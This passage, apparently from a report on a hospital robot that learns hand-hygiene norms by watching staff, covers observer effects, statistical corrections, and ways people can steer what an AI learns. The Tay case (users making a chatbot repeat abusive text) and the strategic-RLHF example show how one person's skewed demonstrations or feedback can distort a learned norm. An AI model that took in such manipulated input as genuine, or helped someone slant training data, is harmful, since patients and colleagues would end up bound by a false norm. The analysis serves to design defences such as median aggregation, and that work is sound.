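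Gaze and pauses are weaker evidence than they might seem. A nurse may look at the robot because it is in her way, or pause because a patient has spoken. Gaze is also not necessary, since viewers in Royka and colleagues' later studies judged an actress's hand movements without seeing her eyes.

Some learners use a simple count to decide whether they are being taught. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), a learner watches a tutor pick colored balls. After five choices in a row that would be improbable in ordinary play, it concludes that the tutor is teaching. This method would miss the best lesson for Norm 1, because that lesson looks just like ordinary work.

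The most reliable cue is an explicit statement. People seem to depend on knowing that a signal was intended. Across six experiments on word learning, *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* found that listeners drew extra conclusions from a speaker's gestures, but not when the gestures weren't part of a deliberate act of communication. On the ward, a nurse can say that she is starting a lesson, or press the button that marks one. This establishes that she means to teach, but not that she is good at it or honest. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites recent evidence that human listeners aren't on guard against speakers who exploit such inferences. A pedagogic learner has no defense against this either.

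### A rule for choosing

The hospital should use a literal learner unless it has evidence that a pedagogic one works better with its own staff. What counts as evidence depends on what the hospital has told them.

| Observation regime | Learner to use | Evidence that the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | Literal | Staff repeat or exaggerate actions near the robot, so they may have noticed it |
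| Announced | Literal, or one that infers teaching and starts from a low probability | Staff walk through rooms much more often than their work requires |
| Taught, with marked lessons | Literal, until a pedagogic learner beats it in a trial | The pedagogic learner recovers known rules more often |

People who don't know the robot is watching can't be teaching it, but a nurse may well be teaching a student. The hospital should record when trainees are present, because the nurse will fit her lesson to what the student doesn't know.

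The door sensors provide a simple check in the other two regimes. Nurses doing ordinary work might walk through another room after one patient in five, while a nurse teaching Norm 1 would do so after more than four in five. In that case, ten marked lessons will usually show which kind of nurse the robot is watching. A nurse who makes two such walks in ten lessons is probably just working, whatever the hospital asked her to do.

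The hospital needs to know the rules in the trial beforehand. It could give each nurse a made-up rule, such as which color of bin takes used gloves, and ask her to teach it by demonstration. Different nurses should get different rules, so that a learner can't score well just by favoring one rule from the start. The hospital should then score each learner on how often it recovers the rule, not on how well it predicts the nurses' movements.

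Even a pedagogic learner that wins the trial should interpret an omission only when the nurse had a chance to act and has marked the lesson as complete. The programmer should also add a few plausible demonstrations to the learner's list and run the learner again. If its preferred norm changes, as it did on the ward when cleaning in passing was added, the robot should ask the nurse whether it needs to clean its hands there.

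## Correct for rule-following that rises under observation

A nurse who isn't trying to teach the robot may still clean her hands more often because someone is watching. Looking for signs of teaching won't reveal this. The hospital has to find out how large the observer effect is and when it appears, then build it into the likelihoods the robot uses.

Hand-cleaning is one of the best-studied cases, because electronic dispensers keep counting after the auditor has gone home.

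### How much an auditor changes hand-cleaning

Hospital researchers usually call the observer effect the Hawthorne effect. They measure it by comparing what staff do in front of a visible auditor with what a dispenser, a camera or an undercover observer records at other times.

Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used a location system that logged every use of soap and handrub in two hospital units for eight months and tracked where the auditors were. Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight about two and a half times as often as dispensers out of sight. The rate jumped only after the auditors arrived, so it is unlikely that the auditors happened to visit at busy moments. The increase was confined to the hallways, with no significant change inside patient rooms.

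Hagel, Reischke and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance*, found that observation had a large effect on hand hygiene inside rooms. A student sat in four-bed intensive care rooms for 48 two-hour sessions and told the nurses in charge that she was observing hand hygiene. The researchers compared dispenser counts from her sessions with counts from the rest of the same shifts. Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, in *Out of sight, out of mind*, made a similar comparison on two transplant wards and found that the effect was strongest in the room nearest the auditor.

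Other researchers measure compliance, the share of required occasions on which staff clean their hands, because a count of cleanings doesn't show how many the rules required. The World Health Organization lists five such occasions: before touching a patient, before a clean or sterile procedure, after a risk of contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (2018), Wu, Lee and colleagues had 38 known observers and 93 undercover students watch staff in a Taiwanese hospital, then matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (2022), Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues used an infrared camera and a machine-learning algorithm to detect when staff in a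 São Paulo intensive care unit touched a patient.

In the newest of these studies, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) compared dispenser counts with observations from ten announced sessions in a German intensive care unit.

| Setting | What the researchers measured | With an observer | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways of two hospital units (2014) | Cleanings per dispenser per hour | 3.75 | 1.48 | 2.5 |
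| Four-bed intensive care rooms (2015) | Cleanings per room per hour | 21 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Two transplant wards | Cleanings per hour in the nearest room | 9.86 | 3.98 | 2.5 |
| Taiwanese hospital (2018) | Compliance | 78% | 55% | 1.4 |
| São Paulo intensive care unit (2022) | Compliance | 65% | 40% | 1.6 |
| German intensive care unit (2026) | Cleanings per patient per hour | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Some of these figures should be read with caution. The observers in São Paulo were uniformed physicians who hid what they were doing, so staff may have reacted to a senior colleague and not to an audit. In the German study, the student recorded 70% compliance, and Rahe and colleagues reduced that by 24% to estimate an unobserved rate of 53%. But their own counts differ by a third, which would put the unobserved rate nearer 47%.

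The whole literature has similar problems. Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, found only nine studies that met their criteria, most of them in one or a few wards and with little evidence that the covert or electronic measurements were accurate. The estimated effects ranged from 4.2% to 65.3%, with a median of 35.6%. It seems safe to conclude that an effect exists on general wards, but its size on any particular ward is largely unknown until someone measures it there.

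The gap depends partly on who is watched and where. Wu and colleagues found a gap of 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians. Known observers would have concluded that nurses were much more careful than physicians (84% against 68%), while undercover students saw almost no difference, with physicians slightly ahead (57% against 54%). The gap was 41 points in outpatient clinics and 11 in intensive care. A newer German study by Otchwemah and colleagues, which Hartmann's *DISINFACTS* (2025) summarizes, found the clearest rise in patient rooms, no significant difference on an intermediate care ward, and lower compliance under observation in waste disposal rooms, though it included few observations there.

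How much rule-following rises also depends on who is watching. The student in Rahe and colleagues' study recorded 70% compliance, but a hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well had recorded between 80% and 85% in the same unit over the years.

The effect ends when the observer leaves. Rahe and colleagues found that hand-cleaning immediately returned to its earlier level, and Vaisman and colleagues found no effect after the first hour. By contrast, people who had trained an AI in the ultimatum game showed a lasting change. An audit seems to change staff's behavior temporarily without changing what they think they should do.

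Hardly any of this research covers situation B, which is its main gap for the ward robot. The World Health Organization's list doesn't include walking through a room without touching anything, so auditors who follow the list don't record it. Casaroto and colleagues' camera ignored such visits by design. A hospital could have ten years of audit records and still no data that would distinguish Norm 1 from Norm 2.

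### Smaller effects elsewhere

The experiments that gave the Hawthorne effect its name are weak evidence for it. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers at the Hawthorne Works factory varied the lighting to see whether it changed how fast women assembled telephone parts. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers responded to the attention. Nobody had formally analyzed the data, and scholars believed them lost until Levitt and List (2011) found them. *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* calls the usual descriptions of the data "entirely fictional".

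New lighting always started on a Monday. Levitt and List found that output rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same as on Mondays when it changed, because Saturdays were always slow. Output was also 3% to 4% higher while experiments were running than before they began, but this difference disappeared with fuller controls for room, month and year. The only evidence left is a slight sign that workers responded more to artificial light, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight.

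This doesn't undermine the hospital studies, which don't rely on the factory's data, but hospital researchers have to avoid the same mistake. In the German intensive care unit, staff cleaned their hands most often between 7 and 9 in the morning, when the student was also there. Rahe and colleagues could separate the effect of her presence from the effect of the time of day only by comparing those hours with the same hours on days when she was absent.

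Being observable has a modest effect across many kinds of helping. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 estimates from 117 papers on giving, volunteering and other ways of helping people. The average correlation between being observable and helping was 0.141. If half of all participants helped, that would mean about 57% of observable participants helped, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap that Wu and colleagues found in Taiwan corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

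The correlation varied considerably around the average. It was 0.100 when people merely had a sense of being watched and 0.352 when there was an observer whose only role was to watch. In one such experiment, the observers stood directly behind the players. The correlation was also larger in laboratories (0.170) than outside them (0.077), although these factors overlap and most of them no longer clearly mattered once Bradley and colleagues analyzed them together. An auditor in the corner of a hospital room is much like those observers, so it isn't surprising that hospitals report effects at the high end.

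Pictures of eyes are a very weak form of observation. Stefanie Northover and colleagues ran two meta-analyses of whether such pictures make people more generous. They found no effect on how much people gave (26 experiments) or on whether they gave anything (27 experiments), as Fradera (2016) reports in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*. In a companion paper, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) found that the pictures had inconsistent effects on moral judgments, or possibly none.

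Other meta-analyses have found larger effects. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) combined 15 experiments in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* and found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behavior by 35%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) pooled 216 estimates of many kinds of behavior in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* and found a small but significant effect of 0.117 standard deviations. Nettle, who ran some of the experiments himself, objects in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022) that the generosity meta-analysis covered only some of the settings in which people had tested the images. But he accepts that the effect has proved fragile and short-lived in the economic games where it first appeared.

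Painted eyes on the robot would therefore probably have little effect on staff. Their behavior is likely to depend more on whether they believe that something is really watching and that what it sees matters.

### Whether an AI observer works like a human one

People seem to care less about what a machine thinks of them than about what a person does. In two experiments with 848 people, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche found in *Honesty in the digital age* that participants cheated about three times as much with a machine as with a person. Giving the machine human features made no difference. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, where Cohn works, participants flipped a coin and reported the results for a cash prize that depended on them. Of those who reported to a person by video call or chat, 9% cheated, compared with 22% of those who reported to a bot. Neither the person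 nor the bot could check the results, so participants probably cheated less with a person because they were uncomfortable lying to somebody, not because they feared getting caught.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less near a robot or digital avatar than when alone if it showed signs of being aware of the situation, even when it couldn't intervene. A machine that visibly pays attention may therefore affect behavior more than having no observer, but less than a human observer would. The experiments used different tasks, so we can't compare the sizes of these effects exactly.

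The hospital studies support the same conclusion. Staff in Hagel and colleagues' study knew that the dispensers, which had been on the walls for months, were monitoring their hand hygiene. They still cleaned their hands only 8 times an hour when the dispensers alone were counting, compared with 21 times when the student was in the room. The study has no figures from before the dispensers were installed, so they may have had some effect of their own, but adding a person made a large difference. However, the dispensers couldn't learn from anyone or hold staff to a rule later, and the ultimatum-game experiments suggest that people do respond to an AI that learns.

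An AI observer may also push behavior in a different direction than a human observer does. Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse ran twelve studies with over 13,000 participants and found that people behave differently when an AI assesses them, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025). The Rotterdam School of Management (2025) adds that people tried to come across as more analytical and less intuitive because they believed that an AI values this most. This is a separate bias rather than a weaker version of the effect a human observer has.

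The people in those studies were presenting themselves for selection, which the nurses aren't. Still, a nurse might guess that a robot wants rules without exceptions and clean her hands on every pass when it is watching, which she wouldn't do for a colleague. If the robot is the only observer, the increase could be smaller than the ward's watched figures suggest, or fall on different occasions. The hospital should therefore estimate the increase from the test group that got the notice but had no human observer.

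### Three errors in the norm the robot learns

The first error is that the rule looks stricter than it is. Before touching a patient, staff clean their hands 60% of the time when unwatched and 90% when watched. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the log-odds of cleaning equal the net value staff place on it, which comes to 0.41 for the unwatched rate and 2.20 for the watched one. A robot that learned from watched staff would therefore value clean hands, relative to its other goals, more than five times as highly as one that learned from unwatched staff. It would accept much longer delays to clean its hands and treat a colleague's ordinary lapse as more serious than anyone on the ward does.

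The second error is that the rule spreads to situations it doesn't cover. Suppose the robot records 100 occasions on which watched staff pass through a room, and 35 of them clean their hands. The robot doesn't know about the observer effect, so it uses the unwatched rates, 10% under Norm 1 and 60% under Norm 2:

$$\frac{P(\text{data}\mid N_2)}{P(\text{data}\mid N_1)} = \left(\frac{0.60}{0.10}\right)^{35}\left(\frac{0.40}{0.90}\right)^{65} \approx 22{,}000$$

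The robot concludes that Norm 2 is about 22,000 times as likely as Norm 1, even though nearly two-thirds of the staff walked past the sink. The 35% rate is only just above the tipping point of 31%, but the error grows with more observations, as it did with the manager beside the tray rack. If ten nurses supplied ten observations each, correcting for repeated observations from the same person would reduce the ratio from 22,000 to about 190, which still favors the wrong norm.

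A robot that knows how often staff clean their hands when watched reaches the opposite conclusion. Under Norm 1, watched staff clean their hands 35% of the time when passing through. Under Norm 2, passing through would require clean hands just as touching a patient does, so watched staff would clean them 90% of the time. The same 35 cleanings and 65 omissions now favor Norm 1 by more than 10³⁸ to 1.

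The closest evidence on whether observation makes people follow a rule where it doesn't apply comes from Hagel and colleagues. Their student counted 2,133 cleanings, of which only 99 (fewer than 5%), or about one an hour, weren't on the World Health Organization's list. This suggests that watched staff in intensive care mostly do more of what the rules require. The figure can't be compared with the ward's 35%, because the student didn't count how often staff passed through without cleaning. Staff also make fewer idle walks through a room in intensive care, where each patient needs eleven cleanings an hour, than on a general ward.

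The third error is harder to detect because it comes from behavior the robot doesn't see. Every workplace has exceptions to its rules that people tolerate without quite approving of them. For example, a nurse cleans her hands, helps a patient sit up, steps away to fetch a glass of water, and hands it over without cleaning her hands again. Suppose staff skip the second cleaning 80% of the time when unwatched and 5% of the time when watched. In 20 such moments, the robot would see about 16 omissions if nobody knew it was there, but only about one if everybody did. It would treat that single omission as a mistake and clean its own hands again before handing over every glass.

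People who are being watched still make the exceptions they would defend in public. A nurse will catch a falling patient with unwashed hands no matter who is watching. Observation may even make these exceptions easier to learn, because fewer careless omissions are mixed in with them. But people stop making the exceptions that everyone normally makes and nobody would want to explain to an auditor. Those exceptions are still part of the practised norm, which is the ward's target.

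### A rough correction goes a long way

The robot needs to know how watched staff would behave under each norm, but the staff follow only one norm and the robot doesn't know which. Situation A helps because both norms require clean hands before touching a patient, so any difference there between watched and unwatched staff must come from being watched.

In situation A, the odds of cleaning rise from 1.5 to 9, a factor of six. Call this factor k. The correction multiplies the unwatched odds under each norm by k:

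$$\frac{p_{\text{watched}}}{1-p_{\text{watched}}} = k\,\frac{p_{\text{unwatched}}}{1-p_{\text{unwatched}}}$$

With k = 6, Norm 1 predicts that watched staff will clean their hands 40% of the time in passing, and Norm 2 predicts 90%. The first figure is slightly above the true 35%, but the data still favor Norm 1 by about 10³⁸ to 1.

Multiplying odds works better than multiplying percentages. Hagel and colleagues found that staff cleaned their hands nearly three times as often under observation, but warned that one can't estimate true compliance by dividing an observed rate by three, because the effect varies with how well staff comply to begin with. On this ward, dividing the observed 90% by three would give 30%, half the real figure, and multiplying the real 60% by three would give an impossible 180%.

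The robot needs only a rough estimate of k. With 35 cleanings in 100 passes, it favors Norm 1 as long as it assumes k is above about 1.2. If Norm 2 were true and watched staff cleaned their hands on 90 of 100 passes, the robot would correctly favor Norm 2 as long as it assumed k was below about 27. Any assumed value between about 1.2 and 27 therefore gives the right answer in both cases.

Published estimates fall well within that range. Wu and colleagues' overall rates imply a k of about 3. An earlier study that Hagel and colleagues describe found that compliance rose from 40% to 47% in units with low compliance and from 79% to 98% in units with high compliance, which gives k values of 1.3 and 13. Even if the hospital used the lowest of these estimates, the robot would favor Norm 1 by about 125 to 1, so most of the error comes from assuming that observation has no effect.

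The correction's weak point is its assumption that k is similar in both situations. This holds on the invented ward, where the values are 6 and 4.8, but real data give mixed support. In Taiwan, the gap was 25 percentage points before touching a patient but only 2 after touching the patient's surroundings. The second figure comes from 56 pairs, and the differences between types of occasion weren't statistically significant. With k = 6, the robot would go wrong if more than about 69% of watched staff cleaned their hands in passing under Norm 1. That could happen if, for example, the auditor was known to disapprove of anyone who walked past a sink. Before trusting the correction, the hospital should use its sensors to compare watched and unwatched staff in situation B too.

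### Waiting for people to get used to it

Many researchers hope to avoid the correction by letting people get used to the observer, which psychologists call habituation. Purssell and colleagues searched for hand-hygiene studies that tested habituation and found none.

Indirect evidence gives little reason to expect that people will get used to being watched. The German hospital's hygiene specialist had watched the same unit for years, yet the staff still cleaned their hands far more when the specialist was watching than when a student was. In Bradley and colleagues' meta-analysis, observability had a larger effect in studies that measured people repeatedly (0.269) than in those that measured them once (0.106), though repeated rounds also give people more chance to build a reputation. People do seem to get used to pictures of eyes. Adam Sparks and Pat Barclay reported in 2013 that the pictures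 increase generosity, but not for long. However, people have good reason to stop responding to a picture, because it can't watch them, and they have no such reason with a robot that really is learning from them.

Longer sessions may inflate compliance more. Casaroto and colleagues describe a study in which compliance climbed during the first ten minutes of an audit and leveled off near 95% once auditors had stayed for more than fifteen minutes, presumably because staff took a while to notice them. This is why some researchers recommend sessions of about 15 minutes. The hospital can still observe for many weeks if each visit is short, but short visits reduce the effect only where staff take time to notice the auditor.

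Discarding early data has the same problem. It helps if behavior starts out unnatural and settles down, as it might during a robot's first week on the ward, when everyone stares at it. But if compliance rises during a session, the first ten minutes are the most natural part, and discarding them leaves the least natural data. A hospital should plot the rate of hand-cleaning against time before deciding what to drop. Even if the rate stays flat, staff may be performing for the robot as much on day sixty as on day one, and only a comparison with unwatched behavior can show whether they have habituated.

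### Hidden observers, sensors and soap

Recording people less visibly removes the cause of the problem, at least until they notice. In hospital interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, one infection-control worker described a nurse getting up to warn colleagues as soon as auditors walked in. Another said that staff didn't recognize student observers for about the first month but then quickly worked out who they were. It is therefore better to keep the data that a hidden observer collects early on.

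Undercover observers also see and remember less. They can't follow a nurse behind a bed curtain or write openly in a notebook. Wu and colleagues taught their students to memorize short codes, such as one for a physician who used handrub between two patients, and to record them after no more than two or three occasions. A nurse may also behave differently in front of any medical student, even without knowing that the student is observing. Even setting aside whether staff should have to consent, covert figures are an estimate of unwatched behavior and may still be somewhat too high.

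Sensors don't get recognized in the same way, and they work all night. But most systems detect only some of the occasions for hand hygiene on the World Health Organization's list, and many need staff to wear a badge. Casaroto and colleagues couldn't show that staff always wore theirs, and suspected that some disliked being monitored. If the people who don't wear their badges also clean their hands less often, the data will overstate how well the ward follows the rules. The São Paulo team also had technical trouble almost half the time while validating its system.

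Physical traces, such as how much soap a ward uses, are inexpensive to collect and hard to fake. Rahe and colleagues found that staff took about the same amount of handrub per cleaning whether or not the student was there (2.9 and 2.8 milliliters), so the total volume used should track the number of cleanings fairly well. But the total doesn't show who cleaned their hands or why, and it includes handrub used by visitors.

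This matters for telling the two norms apart. Suppose unwatched staff touch patients 100 times and pass through a room 20 times. Under Norm 1, they would clean their hands 62 times, 60 before touching patients and 2 when passing through. Under Norm 2, they would clean them 72 times. But slightly more careful staff, who cleaned their hands before 70% of touches, would also clean them 72 times under Norm 1, so no amount of soap data can separate the two explanations.

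Dispenser counts are more useful for estimating how much observation changes behavior. Rahe and colleagues detected the effect with only ten sessions over about five weeks, which they compared with other days in the same rooms. To turn counts into rates and calculate k, the hospital would need door and bed sensors on the ward to measure the number of occasions. It could then keep its human observers, who can see what a nurse was doing when she reached for the dispenser, and use k to correct what they record.

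## Limit people's power to steer the norm toward their own interests

The correction for being watched assumes that an audience changes everyone's behavior on the ward in the same direction. But nurses who care about what the robot learns may change their behavior in different directions. A nurse who wants a stricter ward can clean her hands on every pass through a room, while a colleague who fears that the hospital will hold her to the robot's standard can skip cleanings she would normally do. No single correction factor undoes both changes, so the hospital has to make steering the norm less rewarding or choose a learning method whose result one person can't change much.

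People may try to steer the norm for at least three reasons: to get better treatment from the AI later, to avoid a harsher standard for themselves, or to spoil the result.

### Steering to get better treatment

Users of recommendation systems often act with future recommendations in mind. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analyzed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. They told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest only that the researchers wanted to learn what music people like. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in behavior couldn't come from the songs.

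People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second group 6.4.

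A wish to please the researchers doesn't fully explain this. Participants who expected recommendations also clicked more on the player's other controls, which the instructions never mentioned. Nearly half of all participants said they do such things in daily life. Some ignore songs they like because they don't want too many similar ones.

Most of these users were probably trying to help the algorithm learn their real tastes, and one listener's recommendations didn't harm other listeners. But a ward robot can't be strict for one nurse and relaxed for another, so nurses who tried to teach it their own preferences would come into conflict. The experiment also suggests that any explanation of how the robot learns will change how nurses act in front of it.

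### Steering to avoid a harsher standard

Factory workers have long held back output so that managers wouldn't raise their quotas. The sociologist Donald Roy described this in a 1952 article about his time as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945, where workers were paid by the piece. On well-paid jobs, the machinists kept their earnings to about $1.25 an hour because they expected the company to cut the rate for any job that earned them more. William Foote Whyte's *Money and Motivation* (1955) describes machinists who added needless movements to slow a job down while a time-study man timed it, because he was using their demonstration to set the standard.

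In 1931 and 1932, researchers at the Hawthorne Works, where the lighting experiments took place, watched 14 men assemble telephone switching equipment in what became known as the bank wiring room. The men had an informal limit on a day's work, and they mocked anyone who exceeded it or punched him on the arm. They kept to the limit even with an observer in the room, so being watched doesn't always make people do more of what their employer wants.

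Economists call the underlying problem the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory pays a dollar for every piece above a weekly quota, then raises the next week's quota by half of the excess. A worker who makes one extra piece earns a dollar this week, but the higher quota costs the worker 50 cents next week, 25 cents the week after, and so on until the whole dollar is gone.

Evidence that employees now do this to AI systems is much weaker. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports that workers are withholding what they know from colleagues because they fear companies will use it to train AI. *Anställda saboterar företagets AI* (Colliander, 2026) describes a survey in which 29% of employees said they knowingly undermine their company's AI strategy. Writer, a company that sells AI, helped produce that survey, and undermining a strategy could mean many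 things besides altering training data. Neither report measures whether people changed what they recorded for an AI.

If the hospital might use the robot's norm to judge nurses, they have a reason to show the robot a lax one. The best remedy is to remove the threat. The hospital can agree in writing with staff representatives not to use what the robot learns to discipline anyone, and it can delete names from the recordings. Staff also have to believe the promise, because fear alone can change how they behave. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson, who wrote the main account of the bank wiring room, noted that none of the men there had ever experienced the things they were guarding against.

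### Steering to spoil the result

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) identifies several faults in the design of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted. The people training Tay knew there was a system to manipulate. They wanted entertainment, while Microsoft wanted the chatbot to imitate a normal person. The pranksters could also outweigh everyone else by sending unusually extreme messages, and a great many of them.

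Tay is an imperfect example of learning, because users produced some of its offensive posts by telling it to repeat what they wrote. But it shows why spoilers need a different remedy. A promise about discipline would mean nothing to someone who enjoys the damage, so the hospital has to limit how much any one person can contribute. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where posting abuse has consequences. Nurses on a ward already face such consequences, because their colleagues can see what they do.

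### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose the robot also has to learn how long to clean its hands. Five staff members want minimum times of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds, and each normally cleans for the time they want. The robot learns the mean, 30 seconds.

The nurse who wants 50 seconds can raise the mean to 50 by cleaning for 150, since her four colleagues clean for 100 seconds in total and the five of them need to total 250. The nurse who wants 10 has much less power. Even if he doesn't clean his hands at all, the mean falls only to 28. Averaging gives more power to people who have more room to exaggerate, and here those are the people who want longer times.

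A standard form of IRL has the same weakness. It chooses a reward under which the robot's behavior would match the demonstrations on average, for example in time spent at the sink. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a demonstrator can quickly compute the best distortion by multiplying the desired average by the number of demonstrators and subtracting what the others contribute, as the nurse did to get 150.

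She also has to guess what her colleagues will do. The nurse who wants 40 seconds could get it by cleaning for 90 if everyone else were honest. If both nurses exaggerate, the five times are 10, 20, 30, 90 and 150, and the robot learns 60 seconds, which is longer than anyone on the ward wants.

Few people would really clean their hands for 150 seconds, because it takes time and looks odd. Let d be the number of seconds a nurse adds, n the number of demonstrators, and G the gap between the time she wants and the honest mean. She chooses d to minimize

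$$\left(\frac{d}{n}-G\right)^2 + c\,d^2$$

The first term is her dissatisfaction with the norm the robot learns, since adding d seconds moves the mean by d/n. The second is the cost of acting, and c measures how much she minds it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d = \frac{Gn}{1+cn^2}$$

G is 20 for the nurse who wants 50 seconds. Suppose c = 0.01, so she minds 10 extra seconds of cleaning as much as a norm 1 second away from her ideal. The table assumes that everyone else is honest and that their mean keeps G at 20.

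| Number of demonstrators | Seconds she adds | Change in the learned norm (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 50 | 38 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 |

The nurse's influence falls with every additional demonstrator, but at first she exaggerates more to make up for her smaller share. Beyond 1/√c demonstrators, which is 10 here, exaggerating has too little effect to justify as much effort, so she does less of it. A pilot with about ten nurses could therefore produce more exaggerated behavior than a smaller or larger one.

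A large group protects the norm only if people steer it separately. If 10 nurses out of 100 agree to add 100 seconds each, they move the norm by 10 seconds. One nurse in a group of ten could do the same alone, because she supplies the same share of the data. A larger group may also make people care less, since the dictators in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment became more selfish when they supplied less of the data.

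Now suppose 200 people demonstrate, 40 for each of the five preferred times, and all of them steer with c = 0.01. Each person's cleaning time is then 1.5 times as far from 30 seconds as the time they want, so the five groups clean for 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds. Nobody can do better by changing only their own cleaning time. The mean is still 30, but the staff look more divided than they are. A hospital can't count on the exaggerations canceling out, because that requires both sides to be equally large and equally willing to steer.

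### Why the median is harder to move

If the robot learns the median, the middle value of the five, it gets 30 seconds whether the last nurse cleans for 50 seconds or 150, and whether the first cleans for 10 or zero.

This makes the median a strategyproof rule, meaning that nobody can gain by misrepresenting what they want. The nurse who wants 50 seconds is already above the median, so raising her time doesn't change it. She could move the median only by going below 30, which would lower it. Similarly, anyone below the median could only raise it, and the nurse in the middle already has what she wants. A group of people who all want a longer time can't raise the median either, since they are all above it.

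The argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favorite time and likes other times less the further they are from it in either direction. Some people's preferences don't fit this pattern. A nurse might want 40 seconds of cleaning but prefer none to a 10-second rinse, which she considers a waste of time. If her two colleagues want zero and 10 seconds, her honest answer gives a median of 10. She does better by pretending to want zero, which lowers the median to zero.

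Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, recounts a result that Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. Suppose a rule uses only people's favorite points, treats everyone equally and never picks an outcome that everyone would agree to change. For single-peaked preferences, such a rule is strategyproof only if it takes the median of people's votes, possibly with some fixed extra votes added. The hospital can use those extra votes to lean toward caution. If it adds two votes for 40 seconds, the seven values are 10, 20, 30, 40, 40, 40 and 50. The median becomes 40, and staff still can't gain by exaggerating. The hospital must choose the extra votes before it sees the data.

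For a choice between two norms, the equivalent of the median is a majority vote with one vote per nurse. The result can be very different from pooling everyone's behavior. Suppose nine nurses each pass through a room 10 times and clean their hands once, as the unwatched rate for Norm 1 predicts. A tenth nurse wants Norm 2 and cleans her hands on every pass. If the robot pools all the passes, one cleaning outweighs two omissions, so after 28 passes she outweighs her colleagues' 90 and the robot favors Norm 2. If the robot instead finds the norm that best fits each nurse and counts nurses, Norm 1 wins nine to one however often she walks through.

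Voting doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. Watched staff clean their hands on 35% of passes. If the robot used the unwatched likelihoods, about 49% of nurses with 10 passes each would vote for Norm 2 at that rate. With the likelihoods for watched staff, 40% under Norm 1 and 90% under Norm 2, the share drops to about 3%. The hospital should therefore correct for the effect of being watched before it counts votes.

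### What the median costs

When nobody steers the norm and preferred times follow a bell curve, a hospital needs about 57% more people to estimate the center as precisely with a median as with a mean.

A more serious drawback is that a large minority may have no effect on the median. If three nurses want 10 seconds and two want 60, the median is 10 and the mean is 30. The two may work with patients who have weak immune systems, yet their wishes would not change the result. Extra votes assigned in advance can change it, but they reflect the hospital's judgment rather than how strongly those nurses feel.

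Many norms involve several quantities, such as how long to clean one's hands and how far to stand from a bed. The usual approach is to take the median of each quantity separately. This is still strategyproof if people judge an outcome by its straight-line distance from their ideal. With any number of people and quantities, the total distance between the outcome and people's ideals is at most about 1.55 times the smallest possible total. Jia proves that, with three or more people, no other strategyproof rule that treats everyone equally has a better worst-case guarantee.

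### Steering through feedback

The same problem arises when people train an AI by judging its behavior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, an algorithm estimates what they value, and the AI learns to produce responses that score well. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), these people start answering strategically once they understand how the system combines their answers.

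Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one person's false feedback can be enough to change the outcome. Their example carries over easily to the ward. Suppose one nurse cares only about the robot's speed and another only about patients' comfort. The robot can behave in a balanced way, which scores 0.5 on each, or in a hurried way, which scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on comfort. With honest feedback, the balanced way wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. But if the first nurse pretends to dislike comfort as much as the second likes it, their opinions on comfort cancel out and the hurried way wins. The first nurse gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

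With more features to misrepresent, a single strategic person can make the learned behavior almost arbitrarily bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if preferences can take any form, a fully strategyproof method with k people achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof relies on a theorem in voting theory by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Either way, it can ignore nearly everything that most people want.

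They avoid this result by assuming that the AI's designers can adjust each feature of its behavior independently. Their method estimates each person's values separately, along with a margin of error. It then takes the median for each feature and chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable values within those margins. The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can shift the median and let people gain slightly by misrepresenting their values.

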